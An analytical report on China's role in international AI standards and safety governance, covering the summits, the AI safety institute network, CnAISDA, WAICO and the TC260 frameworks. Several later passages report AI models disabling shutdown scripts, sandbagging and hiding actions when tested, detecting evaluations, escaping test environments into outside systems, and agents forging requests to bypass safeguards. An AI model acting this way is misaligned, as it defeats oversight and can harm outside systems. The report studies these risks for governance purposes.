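Trade obligations affect how China makes standards. When China presented the 2025 adoption rules, Xiao Han, an official at the market regulator, described the WTO agreement on technical barriers to trade as a legal basis for adopting international standards, according to a transcript translated by SESEC. China also suspended its WAPI standard under pressure from trading partners. *China's WAPI Policy*, a law article written after the suspension, treats the case as typical of Chinese trade barriers in high technology. But the same WTO duties apply to washing machines and AI, so they cannot explain why China follows international standards much more closely for washing machines than for AI.

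Commercial interest explains that difference better. Xiao called adopted standards a "passport" for Chinese exporters and said that small firms could adopt a standard more cheaply than they could develop one. In nine groups of consumer goods, the share of Chinese standards consistent with international ones rose from 81 per cent in 2016 to 96 per cent in 2022, according to China Daily, and a senior official said this kind of coordination had increased trade. The same motive can also lead China away from international standards. Sheehan and colleagues say that in the 1990s and early 2000s it wrote different ones to keep foreign technology out. Commercial interest explains encryption less well, since the government had security reasons for wanting Chinese algorithms as well as companies to protect.

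There is also good evidence that China learned from taking part, though mostly about procedure. China and Germany have worked together on standards for automated manufacturing since 2015, preparing joint proposals for international bodies. *Cooperation and Contestation* (Fuchs, 2024) reports that German participants hoped to "socialise" China into the international system and keep their firms' access to its market, while the Chinese wanted to learn how standards work is done. A German expert told Fuchs that the Chinese had begun to share ideas they would normally keep to themselves. *Diffusion of Practice* (Fuchs and Eaton, 2022) describes the result as a spread of practice. Eaton's later *Practice diffusion* argues that China now passes its own practice on to other countries to lay the foundations of a standards regime centred on itself.

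The November 2025 plenary in Chengdu of JTC 1, SC 42's parent committee, shows how far this learning has gone. Japan, the United States and the United Kingdom questioned the scope of a subcommittee on brain-computer interfaces. The subcommittee's Chinese chair answered them, and a group of experts will now try to clarify the scope. This exchange was very different from the walkout in Prague, although the stakes were lower and the published account, translated by SESEC, is China's own. According to that account, which lists the posts and projects the 29 Chinese delegates won, they completed all their tasks.

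So far this looks like what Johnston calls mimicking. Persuasion would be the better explanation if China adopted an international limit that cost its companies money and brought no trade benefit. None of the AI standards that SESEC describes is a clear example of such a limit.

### Technical form and political values

Most of what China has adopted or borrowed in AI concerns technical form, such as shared terms, management procedures and ways of describing risk. Two countries can agree on all of these and still disagree about what counts as harm. A management standard can require a company to identify its chatbot's risks, assign someone to deal with them and keep records. Following the same standard, a European company might list leaks of personal data as a serious risk, and a Chinese company might also list political criticism of the government. Zhu notes that a Chinese security standard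 for generative AI, written by another committee, TC260, lists violations of "core socialist values" first among the risks.

Agreement on form still helps with safety testing, but it does little for privacy or limits on surveillance, which depend on what the law allows the state to do. Chinese committees do write privacy standards, including one in progress on processing data without exposing it. That technique can keep a company from seeing its customers' records, but police access to those records still depends on the law.

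European standards bodies have kept to the technical side in their recent contacts with China. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chairs the European committee on AI standards, spoke at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 and met people from CESI and the Chinese mirror committee. CEN-CENELEC, the European organisations he represented, said the two sides discussed each other's regulation and possible cooperation on governance, testing and methods, but it announced no joint standard. A common way to measure how often a face recognition system misidentifies people could suit both sides, but China would first check whether a common rule on when the authorities may use such a system complied with its own laws.

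## What happened when AI safety forums invited China, and when they left it out?

ISO and ITU have little choice about admitting China, but the host of an AI summit can decide whom to invite. The British government had to decide in 2023, when it planned the first summit, held at Bletchley Park. Since then, some forums have included China and others have left it out, which allows a rough comparison.

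### The dispute over Bletchley

Some researchers thought the summit might be the only good chance to bring China into AI governance. Garfinkel and Heim's *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?* describes a workshop that the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, ran beforehand. Several participants pointed out that the OECD and the G7 would exclude China by default, and that the UN struggles to make progress. They expected China to accept rules more readily if it had helped to write them. They also thought its AI policy was still "plastic" but would become harder to change as it issued more regulations. Fynn Heide, who studied Chinese AI policy at the Centre, argued that the summit could influence China for the better.

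Two others publicly supported including China. Tobias Ellwood, the MP who chaired the House of Commons Defence Committee, compared AI with nuclear power and warned that its dangers would cross borders. Huw Roberts, a doctoral student at Oxford, argued that China had regulated AI earlier than Britain or the United States and had useful experience to offer.

Air Street Press, the publication of a venture capital firm, reported both arguments and rejected them. It argued that China's AI rules serve political control more than safety, that China had broken promises to the WTO and tried to subvert the ITU, and that democracies should agree among themselves before inviting an adversary with a clear plan. It reported that the EU, the United States and Japan had all objected to the invitation. At the workshop, the main worry was that China's presence might put off other governments, cause more arguments,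 and stop people from speaking freely on some subjects.

Much of the evidence of China's bad faith came from bodies where it had votes or commercial interests, and a summit declaration doesn't give it either. The advice that democracies should first agree among themselves is harder to dismiss, because it would make sense even if China negotiated honestly.

### Who signed what

Britain invited China to only part of its 2023 AI Safety Summit. According to DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025), the Chinese delegation consisted of academics led by a vice minister of science and technology. China joined 27 other countries and the EU in agreeing to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They recognised that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and resolved to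 support an "internationally inclusive network" of research on frontier AI safety.

The following day, ten countries and the EU, but not China, met ten AI companies. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), they agreed to collaborate on testing new models, work towards shared methods, and share results where it was safe. This agreement was more practical than the declaration.

CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* reports that South Korea and Britain divided the Seoul summit of May 2024 in the same way, inviting China only to the ministers' meeting. The leaders' session brought together the same ten countries and the EU. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces the leaders' declaration and an annex in which they announced a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners" on the science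 of AI safety. The plan at Bletchley had been for an "internationally inclusive" network.

At the ministers' meeting, 27 countries and the EU agreed to identify thresholds at which the risks from a frontier model would be severe unless developers took precautions. Their examples included a model that could help terrorists make chemical or biological weapons and one that could evade human oversight. The United States joined the agreement. China attended the meeting but did not join, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024).

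It is not clear why. The ministers' statement does not contain the phrase "democratic values", which the leaders had promised to promote and China would have found hard to accept. The ministers recognised a role for governments in promoting credible outside evaluation of frontier models, and gave a leading part in cooperation to AI safety institutes, which China did not have at the time. China may have objected to the substance, or to a process that others had designed without it.

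China and the United States switched positions at the Paris summit in February 2025. China sent Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing as President Xi Jinping's special envoy and signed the final declaration. The newsletter Geopolitechs noted that the United States and Britain did not sign. In New Delhi a year later, China and the United States both endorsed a declaration that dealt mainly with spreading the benefits of AI and relied on voluntary initiatives.

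| Text | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | Joined | Joined |
| Bletchley statement on safety testing (2023) | Not at the session | Joined |
| Seoul leaders' declaration and its annex (2024) | Not at the session | Joined |
| Seoul ministers' statement (2024) | Attended but did not join | Joined |
| Paris declaration (2025) | Joined | Did not join |
| New Delhi declaration (2026) | Joined | Joined |

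### Did China's presence weaken the texts?

The hosts have not published the drafts, so outsiders cannot trace China's effect on particular sentences, but the finished texts offer some clues. The Bletchley Declaration twice allows for differences in "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks" and never mentions democracy. The Seoul ministers' statement, which China did not join, is much more specific about dangerous capabilities. This is roughly what one would expect if China had diluted the first text but not the second.

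But the Seoul ministerial statement, which China did not sign, also leaves out the word "democracy". Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Rwanda did sign it, and such a varied group would probably have avoided the word with or without China. China also did not insist on removing human rights from the Bletchley text, which mentions them three times. The Seoul statement may be more specific simply because ministers had already agreed at Bletchley that the risks were serious and needed something new to agree on.

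The Seoul meeting also shows that a reluctant country has little power over a text that governments join individually. China could not block the ministers' statement, so the others published it without China. A host that badly wants China's signature may still soften a draft to get it, but the Seoul hosts evidently did not soften theirs enough.

Safety received less attention in Paris, where China signed the summit statement. Many Chinese participants told Geopolitechs that the emphasis had moved from safety to development and innovation. China may have welcomed this, but the change had other causes. The EU was by then eager to compete in AI, and US Vice President J.D. Vance used the summit to attack European regulation, which surprised some Chinese visitors.

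The record is only a weak test of the prediction that an early invitation would make China willing to help write the rules. China signed the declaration at Bletchley and declined a more demanding text six months later, but Britain had not really given it a role in writing the rules. Chinese delegates could attend the meetings that produced general declarations, while other governments planned joint testing elsewhere. The opponents' fears about unproductive talks also did not come true, because participants could move sensitive subjects to a smaller meeting, as Garfinkel and Heim had suggested they might.

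### Expert reports and the UN

China has taken part more steadily in collecting evidence. According to a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament, governments at Bletchley backed a report on the state of the science led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist. It became the International AI Safety Report, and China nominated Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, to the report's expert advisory panel. According to the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit day 1 and 2 programme* (2024), the ministers' session was for the 30 countries taking part in the report, along with the EU and the UN. China was therefore helping to assess the risks of frontier AI while declining to join the ministers' plan for thresholds.

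The two positions are compatible, because an expert who helps summarise research does not commit his government to test or restrict anything. Such a report can still be useful if Chinese officials trust it more because a Chinese scientist worked on it, though his place on the panel does not show that they do.

The same applies to the UN's scientific panel, whose members serve as individuals. When the General Assembly approved the 40 members in February 2026, China voted in favour and the United States against. China also supports the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It prefers the UN partly because developing countries, many of them sympathetic to China, have a majority there.

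Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, argue that the United States is making a mistake by keeping its distance from such forums. They concede that China's engagement may be more for show than substance, but still expect China to gain goodwill and promote its own rules. They recommend more American participation, and are less worried about what China does at the UN than about what happens if the United States stays away.

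### A network without China

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes grew out of meetings that China did not attend. Nine of its ten founding members came from the group that had met separately at Bletchley and Seoul. The tenth was Kenya. The EU represented Germany and Italy. The US Commerce Department hosted the first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024.

Elmgren and Guest write in *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* that China did not receive an invitation. DigiChina reports that individual experts from Chinese institutions joined some of the San Francisco meetings. The organisers were therefore willing to hear from Chinese scientists without offering China membership.

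China had no AI safety institute and had not signed the leaders' annex in Seoul that proposed the Network, but neither fact explains its absence on its own. Kenya joined despite both, and Australia joined without an institute. The organisers could have found a way to admit China if they had wanted to.

China had also made itself easier to leave out by not having a national AI safety institute. In July 2024 two of its best-known AI scientists, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, publicly called for one so that China could join the growing network, but the government hesitated. Elmgren and Guest suggest that rival institutions in Beijing and Shanghai both wanted the role, and that China did not like to be seen following a British and American model. Creating an institute and then not being invited would also have been embarrassing. If so, China was slow to create one partly because it expected to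 be excluded, and without one it had no obvious representative to send. DigiChina thinks the missing institute explains at least part of China's absence, but says the full explanation is unclear.

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and removed "safety" from the Network's name. Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented the change as a response to the pace of AI development and a closer focus on the science of measurement. The ten members stayed the same.

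### Would China have slowed the Network down?

The Network published its first list of agreed practices for evaluating AI in February 2026, 15 months after it began work. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight of them. For example, evaluators should decide an evaluation's purpose before running it, report their methods in enough detail for others to repeat the work, and state how uncertain their results are. They should also check how models behave in different languages and cultures, because a safeguard that works in English may fail in another language. Britain, as coordinator, said it would lead work to turn the members' shared lessons into more detailed guidance later in 2026.

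These rules are sensible but fairly general, and it is hard to see why Chinese scientists would have opposed them. Chinese evaluators might have improved the work on languages. Even with a small, friendly membership that excluded China, the list took more than a year to produce.

China's presence would probably have caused more trouble over the questions that members left open, such as how much evaluators should disclose. A detailed account of how to bring out a model's dangerous abilities helps other evaluators, but also anyone who wants to misuse the model. The ten members, most of them American allies, could not settle this. If China had taken part, some of them would probably have said less about their own methods.

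Including China could also have weakened American support. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) gives the US government's aims as practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The last of these would have been awkward to pursue in a body that included China. If China's membership had led the United States to withdraw, the Network would have lost the country with the most advanced AI laboratories. That risk is a better argument for exclusion than slower drafting, though it depends more on American politics than on anything China did.

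Leaving China out also had drawbacks. Chinese developers can read the published guidance, but they did not help write it and have not committed to using it. Foreign institutes that want to talk to China have to work out for themselves which Chinese body has the expertise or authority. Some hold talks anyway. The UK's institute met the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance in October 2024, a month before the San Francisco meeting. Elmgren and Guest recommend similar contacts on narrow subjects, such as testing whether a model could help a novice build a biological weapon.

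### CnAISDA as a claim to a seat

Three months after the San Francisco meeting, China launched its counterpart to the institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), at the Paris summit. The association had first appeared shortly before the summit. It brings together eight existing research bodies, including Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

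Much about CnAISDA's launch suggests its main audience was foreign. DigiChina found that CnAISDA's website was only in English and had many broken links, and that Chinese social media hardly mentioned the organisation. CnAISDA described its role there as "representing China in dialogue and collaboration" with similar institutions abroad. An official list of summit events called it the Chinese equivalent of an AI safety institute, and nobody had announced a director.

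Geopolitechs described CnAISDA as a loose network with no secretariat, and expected it to represent China abroad but not to test models itself, at least in the short term. That would make it a rather weak counterpart to the British and American institutes, which had already jointly tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic. CnAISDA did give foreign governments a Chinese body to invite, but they did not offer China membership in the Network, which still had no Chinese member when it changed its name ten months later.

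CnAISDA is the clearest case of a Chinese organisation that took its form from the Network. China might well have created a national institute for domestic reasons, but without foreign institutes to talk to, it would hardly have needed an association with an English website and a diplomatic role. This does not show that exclusion was the cause, because an invitation in 2024 would also have required China to choose a representative and might have produced something similar a few months earlier.

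### WAICO

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is much more ambitious. Premier Li Qiang announced the plan in July 2025, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). A council of members makes decisions and can set up working groups, and a secretariat carries out the decisions, according to SESEC. Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran, Tanzania and Georgia, signed within about two weeks of the 2026 ceremony, the Chinese foreign ministry announced in EIN Presswire's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives*.

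WAICO has friendly but informal ties to the UN. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative Xi announced in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). His presence lent WAICO some legitimacy without giving the UN any control over it. China often says the UN should be the main forum for governing AI, so its decision to found a separate organisation needs some explanation.

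Part of the explanation is what WAICO offers. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reported that Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years. He also told the conference that countries should oppose "overstretching" national security in AI, a criticism of restrictions on technology. The Indian Express' *In China’s creation of new global AI body* notes a growing concern that rich countries might use safety and ethics as a pretext for denying technology to others. A government that shares this concern has reason to join WAICO, whatever it thinks of Chinese safety standards.

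Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared the proposed organisation with 14 other AI bodies and agreements shortly before the signing. They scored how strongly each one emphasised certain principles, from 0 to 1, and combined the scores as follows:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

WAICO scored +2, the UN's panel and dialogue 0, and the Network −1. WAICO and China's 2023 initiative were the only two in the sample that had both a high score and membership open to every state.

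The formula makes safety and development look more opposed than they are. A body that gave full weight to sovereignty, development, openness and safety, but none to rights, would also score +2, so WAICO's score does not show that it neglects safety. Most of the authors work at Tsinghua University, which is a member of CnAISDA, and they had to judge WAICO by its stated plans. Their finding about membership is stronger. WAICO does not ask its members to share political values, whereas the authors classify the Network as a body that does.

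Outside experts disagree about what WAICO is for. In *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), published by CEIAS, a think tank in Slovakia, Michael Caster of the free-speech organisation ARTICLE 19 calls it part of a strategy of building parallel institutions. He expects its members to grow used to China's approach and then promote it in more influential forums. CEIAS researcher Veronika Blablová sees it mostly as a new framework for projects China was already running with individual countries. She thinks Chinese norms are more likely to spread with Chinese models and equipment than through official documents.

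### Did exclusion lead China to build its own?

Geopolitechs reported in early 2025 that the Chinese delegation in Paris saw the Network as an attempt to make Western testing methods a de facto standard without China. Some Chinese experts feared that China might feel forced to set up a rival system. Li proposed WAICO five months later.

The idea behind WAICO is older than the Network, though the order of events could suggest that WAICO was a response to it. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative came out in October 2023, days before Bletchley, to which China had been invited, and more than a year before the San Francisco meeting. It already called for respect for national sovereignty and a smaller gap between rich and poor countries. SESEC traces WAICO to this initiative and sees the organization as the result of years of Chinese effort to shape an alternative to existing institutions.

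WAICO also does different work from the Network. Membership of the Network would have given China a say in how evaluators test advanced models. But China would still have wanted to train officials from Africa, find users for Chinese AI, and gather a large group of friendly governments, and membership would not have given it a way to do those things.

China has also founded or promoted international bodies in other fields. Expansión's *WAICO* (2026) groups the organisation with bodies such as the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank and a new organisation for international mediation. China was already a member of the World Bank when it founded the investment bank, so a seat in an existing institution did not stop it from creating another in which it has more influence. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, presents WAICO as an answer to developing countries' demands, not as a reply to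 exclusion. Official accounts are weak evidence of motive, however, because governments are reluctant to admit that they founded an organisation in response to exclusion.

China would probably have created something like WAICO even if it had joined the Network in 2024. Its exclusion may have affected the timing, and it certainly helped China promote the organization to developing countries. Chinese leaders can tell those countries that others write the rules in private, and the Network's membership makes that claim easier to believe.

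American pressure may now divide the two groups further. *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reported that the United States was drafting a letter telling 35 countries they could not belong to both camps. If Washington enforced such a rule, Kenya might have to leave either the Network or WAICO, and the Network could lose its only African member.

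WAICO could help with AI safety. Blablová cites studies in which prompts bypassed the safeguards of some leading Chinese models more easily than those of comparable Western ones. Many WAICO members are likely to use Chinese models, so they would benefit if the organisation pressed for better testing. Its council can set up a working group on testing, but the projects China has announced so far are mainly about training and access.

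## Has contact with foreign AI safety work changed Chinese practice?

There is good evidence that foreign ideas about AI safety have reached Chinese scientists and the officials they advise, but much less evidence that these ideas have changed what Chinese companies do. Chinese scientists have met foreign AI safety researchers regularly since 2023, mostly in settings that did not require membership. Any effect of these meetings on how Chinese companies build AI had to pass from the scientists to officials, and from officials to developers.

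### How CnAISDA came about

*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reconstructs the history of CnAISDA from dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language articles and Party documents. It reports that some Chinese technical experts were worried about catastrophic risks from AI by the late 2010s. In 2021 the Ministry of Science and Technology published ethical norms that called for AI to stay under human control at all times. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University professor who advises the State Council, chaired the advisory body behind the norms. The AI summits began two years later, so they were not the source of China's call for human control.

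In 2023 Chinese experts began to voice concerns about the dangers of AI jointly with foreigners. In May, Chinese academics and executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

The main track-two channel (talks between people who do not speak for their governments) has been the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of computing's Turing Award, is one of the main conveners. The first dialogue, in October 2023, produced an open letter, signed in Oxford, in which prominent Chinese and Western scientists called for coordinated global action to stop uncontrolled frontier AI development from posing "unacceptable risks to humanity". By mid-2025 the dialogues had produced three statements warning of existential risks from advanced AI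 that goes rogue or is used maliciously. Xue had signed two of them. He and Yao also wrote an article with Western scientists for the journal Science about extreme risks, including an irreversible loss of human control.

These signatures don't show that the dialogues changed anyone's mind, since Yao and Xue may already have held such views. But Yao also gave his warnings in China, saying at the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai that people were "going to be eliminated" if they did nothing about AI.

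Foreign contact had a more visible effect on what these scientists asked their government to create. Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes at Bletchley. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea of a Chinese institute in reply to comments from the US-based scientist Max Tegmark. A month later the Communist Party's leaders called for an "AI safety supervision and regulation system". The official explanation of that decision mentioned jobs, privacy and international relations, so the leaders may not have had frontier risks in mind. In September Zeng Yi, the scientist China had nominated to the International AI Safety Report's advisory panel, showed a slide at the UN about a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". CnAISDA launched five months later under a Chinese name that translates literally as that phrase.

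Singer and colleagues see the launch as a victory for a small group of well-connected experts who had warned about catastrophic risks for years. They also think the government backed the group mostly because it wanted to take part in global discussions. The name puts "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese, which suits both purposes.

The British institute started with about £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. In mid-2025 CnAISDA appeared to have no budget, research teams or dedicated staff of its own. Some of its members do test models, among them the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), although the quality of the tests is sometimes unclear. An official of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, has publicly confirmed that the government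 supports CnAISDA, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*

Singer and colleagues see CnAISDA as proof that ideas about AI safety can spread between political systems without formal international institutions, a conclusion that is awkward for supporters of formal inclusion. China attended Bletchley, but most of the contact they describe took place in dialogues, conferences and joint publications, which continued while the Network was forming without China.

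### Three versions of the TC260 framework

National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260) writes standards under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. It has published a new version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024, so readers can compare versions to see when official language first included a new concern.

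TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) lists loss of control last among the risks, under the heading of ethics. It says in one sentence that AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from humans. The list does not include models that deceive their evaluators, escape from test environments or improve themselves.

In version 2.0 the committee added that AI might first make a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. The committee also made preventing loss of control a principle. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, point to practical suggestions, such as "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations, and to a longer discussion of how terrorists might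 use AI to learn about weapons. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* describes a new scale of five risk levels and a new category of "derivative" risks, such as job losses, that arise when AI spreads through society.

The newest version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), deals much more with what models have already done. In the preface, the committee writes that AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves, and asks whether humans will be able to foresee and control the result. The list of risks now includes models that take permissions or resources without authorisation, deceive evaluators, hide their abilities and refuse instructions. These risks appear near the top, beside ordinary technical faults such as invented answers.

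A box in version 3.0 gives examples. Some models disabled a shutdown script to finish a task. Others recognised that they were being tested and deliberately did badly, or hid what they had done. Others broke out of a test environment to raise their scores and intruded into real outside systems.

The committee attributes these examples to "industry reports" without naming a company, but American models were probably responsible for the intrusions. Reuters journalists examined more than 200 documents and interviewed a dozen people for *China's AI agents can lie and scheme*, published in The Straits Times. They found no evidence that a Chinese AI agent, a program that carries out tasks largely on its own, had independently escaped to the wider internet. An OpenAI agent, however, had escaped from its test environment in July and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.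 Chinese officials thus took foreign incidents seriously enough to include them in national guidance, but they could have learned about them from the news rather than through contact with foreign safety researchers.

Other wording in version 3.0 comes from the Party. The fifth principle calls for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, the same three measures that the Politburo listed after a study session on AI in April 2025. The Party also seems to have adopted wording from TC260, which introduced the term "derivative risks" in 2025. In July 2026, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference that the authorities should watch both intrinsic and derivative risks. He also said that AI should "always remain under human control".

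How closely the framework matches Western thinking depends on which parts one reads. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* argues that TC260 shares some of the fears behind Western developers' safety policies, such as AI that helps people build weapons of mass destruction or copies itself. It also notes that China's 2025 emergency plan put AI security incidents in the same category as earthquakes and epidemics. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that Chinese and Western ideas of safe AI differ fundamentally. One reason for the confusion is that *anquan* means both safety and security in Chinese. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary, finds foreign export controls and threats to the state's ideology in the same list of risks as runaway models. The list already included export controls in 2024.

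### Guidance and binding rules

The TC260 framework is voluntary. Chinese law on generative AI applies when a company offers a service to the public in mainland China. The analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that regulators can then inspect training data and algorithms and require a security assessment before launch, but that no outside evaluator has a right to ongoing access while a company trains a model. Sheehan and Singer write that China has made binding AI rules mainly to control politically sensitive content.

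A law built around public services is poorly suited to the dangers in version 3.0, because a model can deceive its evaluators or break out of a test environment before the public has used it. Many Chinese developers also publish their models' weights, the trained numbers that let others run and modify a model, and Zhao says this may not clearly count as providing a service.

The rules may be starting to change. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States does. TC260 published a draft plan for standards four months after version 1.0, though the standards that Sheehan and Singer report as finished by October 2025 covered the labelling of AI-generated content. In May 2026 the internet regulator and two other government bodies named "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents and called on developers to better detect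 and block improper behaviour, according to Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*. China has also started drafting a mandatory national standard on agent safety. Brian Tse, who runs the safety research group Concordia AI, says it would be the world's first such standard.

### What Chinese companies have promised

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, AI developers from several countries signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish safety frameworks setting out risk thresholds and the steps they would take when a model reached one. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at the time. 01.AI and MiniMax signed around the time of the Paris summit.

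In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed domestic AI safety commitments drafted by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which the industry ministry guides. AI Frontiers describes the commitments as closely mirroring the Seoul text. CnAISDA reissued them in July 2025 with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks and international cooperation, and DeepSeek did not sign that version.

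The resemblance between the two texts would be hard to explain without foreign influence. It is also a good example of what Johnston calls mimicking, or copying a group's language. AI Frontiers reported in 2025 that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them. Foreign signatories' compliance was also patchy, so the failure was partly due to a general weakness of voluntary promises.

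The Shanghai AI Laboratory went further than the companies. In July 2025 it and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks, along with tests of Chinese and foreign models. The tests covered dangers that Chinese evaluators had seldom studied, such as strategic deception, and the laboratory used Inspect, the British institute's evaluation software. Its work shows that foreign methods have changed how some Chinese scientists test AI. But the laboratory is a state-backed research body testing other organisations' models, so its work is weak evidence of what Alibaba or DeepSeek do before a launch.

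### What the companies have done

SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, made the most recent count of companies' published safety tests, as reported in The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. It looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, and found a published safety result for the specific model in 31 cases, or 3.6 per cent. It accepted many kinds of test, including tests for toxic output and privacy. Only nine of the 857 models, about 1 per cent, had a result available by launch.

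These percentages probably make the companies look worse than they are. The count includes releases from a time when few developers anywhere tested for catastrophic risks, and with so many releases, it must also include many minor models. Companies may also test without publishing the results. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figures for the United States, so its study does not show how much more often American laboratories publish results.

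According to SemiAnalysis, no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all published safety reports for some of their major models. Google DeepMind (2025) also explains in its framework how it looks for early signs of severe risks and decides whether they are acceptable, and it added another set of capability levels in April 2026. The American companies are well ahead in disclosure, although their reports do not cover every release and mostly describe tests the companies ran on their own models.

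Chinese companies can also take part in official tests. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT invites developers to register for its assessments. A company that expects a bad result can presumably stay away.

Withholding a model costs a company sales, so it would be stronger evidence of changed priorities than publishing a test. No Chinese developer appears to have publicly held one back for safety reasons. Anthropic initially limited access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, and ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* considers what might happen when a Chinese company builds something similar. The company might release it or give access first to ministries and then to trusted firms, or the state might keep it secret. Foreigners would have trouble telling whether the state was keeping the model secret out of concern about safety or because it wanted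 to use it against them.

There is some evidence of caution inside companies. In September 2026 DeepSeek disclosed that agents in its training system had tried to forge user requests and get around safeguards, and said it had tightened access controls. The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) reports that a DeepSeek paper, co-written by the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, warns that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy". The change in controls followed a problem in DeepSeek's own systems, so it is little evidence either way about the influence of foreign contact.

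### Could something else explain the changes?

Domestic politics explains much of Chinese practice. The Party wants AI to drive economic growth, and it wants to keep control, including over information. These aims account for why the rules concentrate on public services and content, and why the leadership is reluctant to slow developers down. They do less to explain why TC260 worried in 2024 about AI copying itself, since Chinese politics gave it no particular reason to.

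Chinese models' growing abilities better explain the timing of version 3.0. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports Neo Research's finding that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro could tell when someone was evaluating them. According to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026), Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the American level in a few months. In August another Chinese model, Kimi K3, got past the controls of a British test environment. A month later TC260 listed both behaviours as risks.

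Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, made a version of this argument in September 2026, when he suggested that Chinese developers might need to advance further before they met the risks that worried American companies. If he is right, Chinese practice would become more cautious as the models improved, with or without foreign meetings. But this does not explain version 1.0, in which TC260 wrote about self-copying in September 2024. The Chinese experiment that Reuters cites, in which a system built on an Alibaba model copied itself without being told to, came out in March 2025, so the committee must have taken the idea from theory or from abroad.

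Even if a change in Chinese practice came from abroad, it may not have come through a meeting. The Seoul commitments, the Science article and the reports of American incidents were all public, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory did not need a seat in the Network to use British software. Nobody has shown that a closed meeting gave Chinese officials or companies a test or a warning they could not have found in print. This is the most serious challenge to the claim that contact matters. The best counterexample is CnAISDA, because its founders wanted a body that could talk to foreign institutes, and reports alone would not have given them that reason to create one.

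A more cynical explanation is that China adopted the language for show. The day after TC260 released version 3.0, a foreign ministry spokesman cited it when reporters asked about American warnings, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). TC260 also publishes an English translation, and version 3.0 names WAICO as a platform for cooperation.

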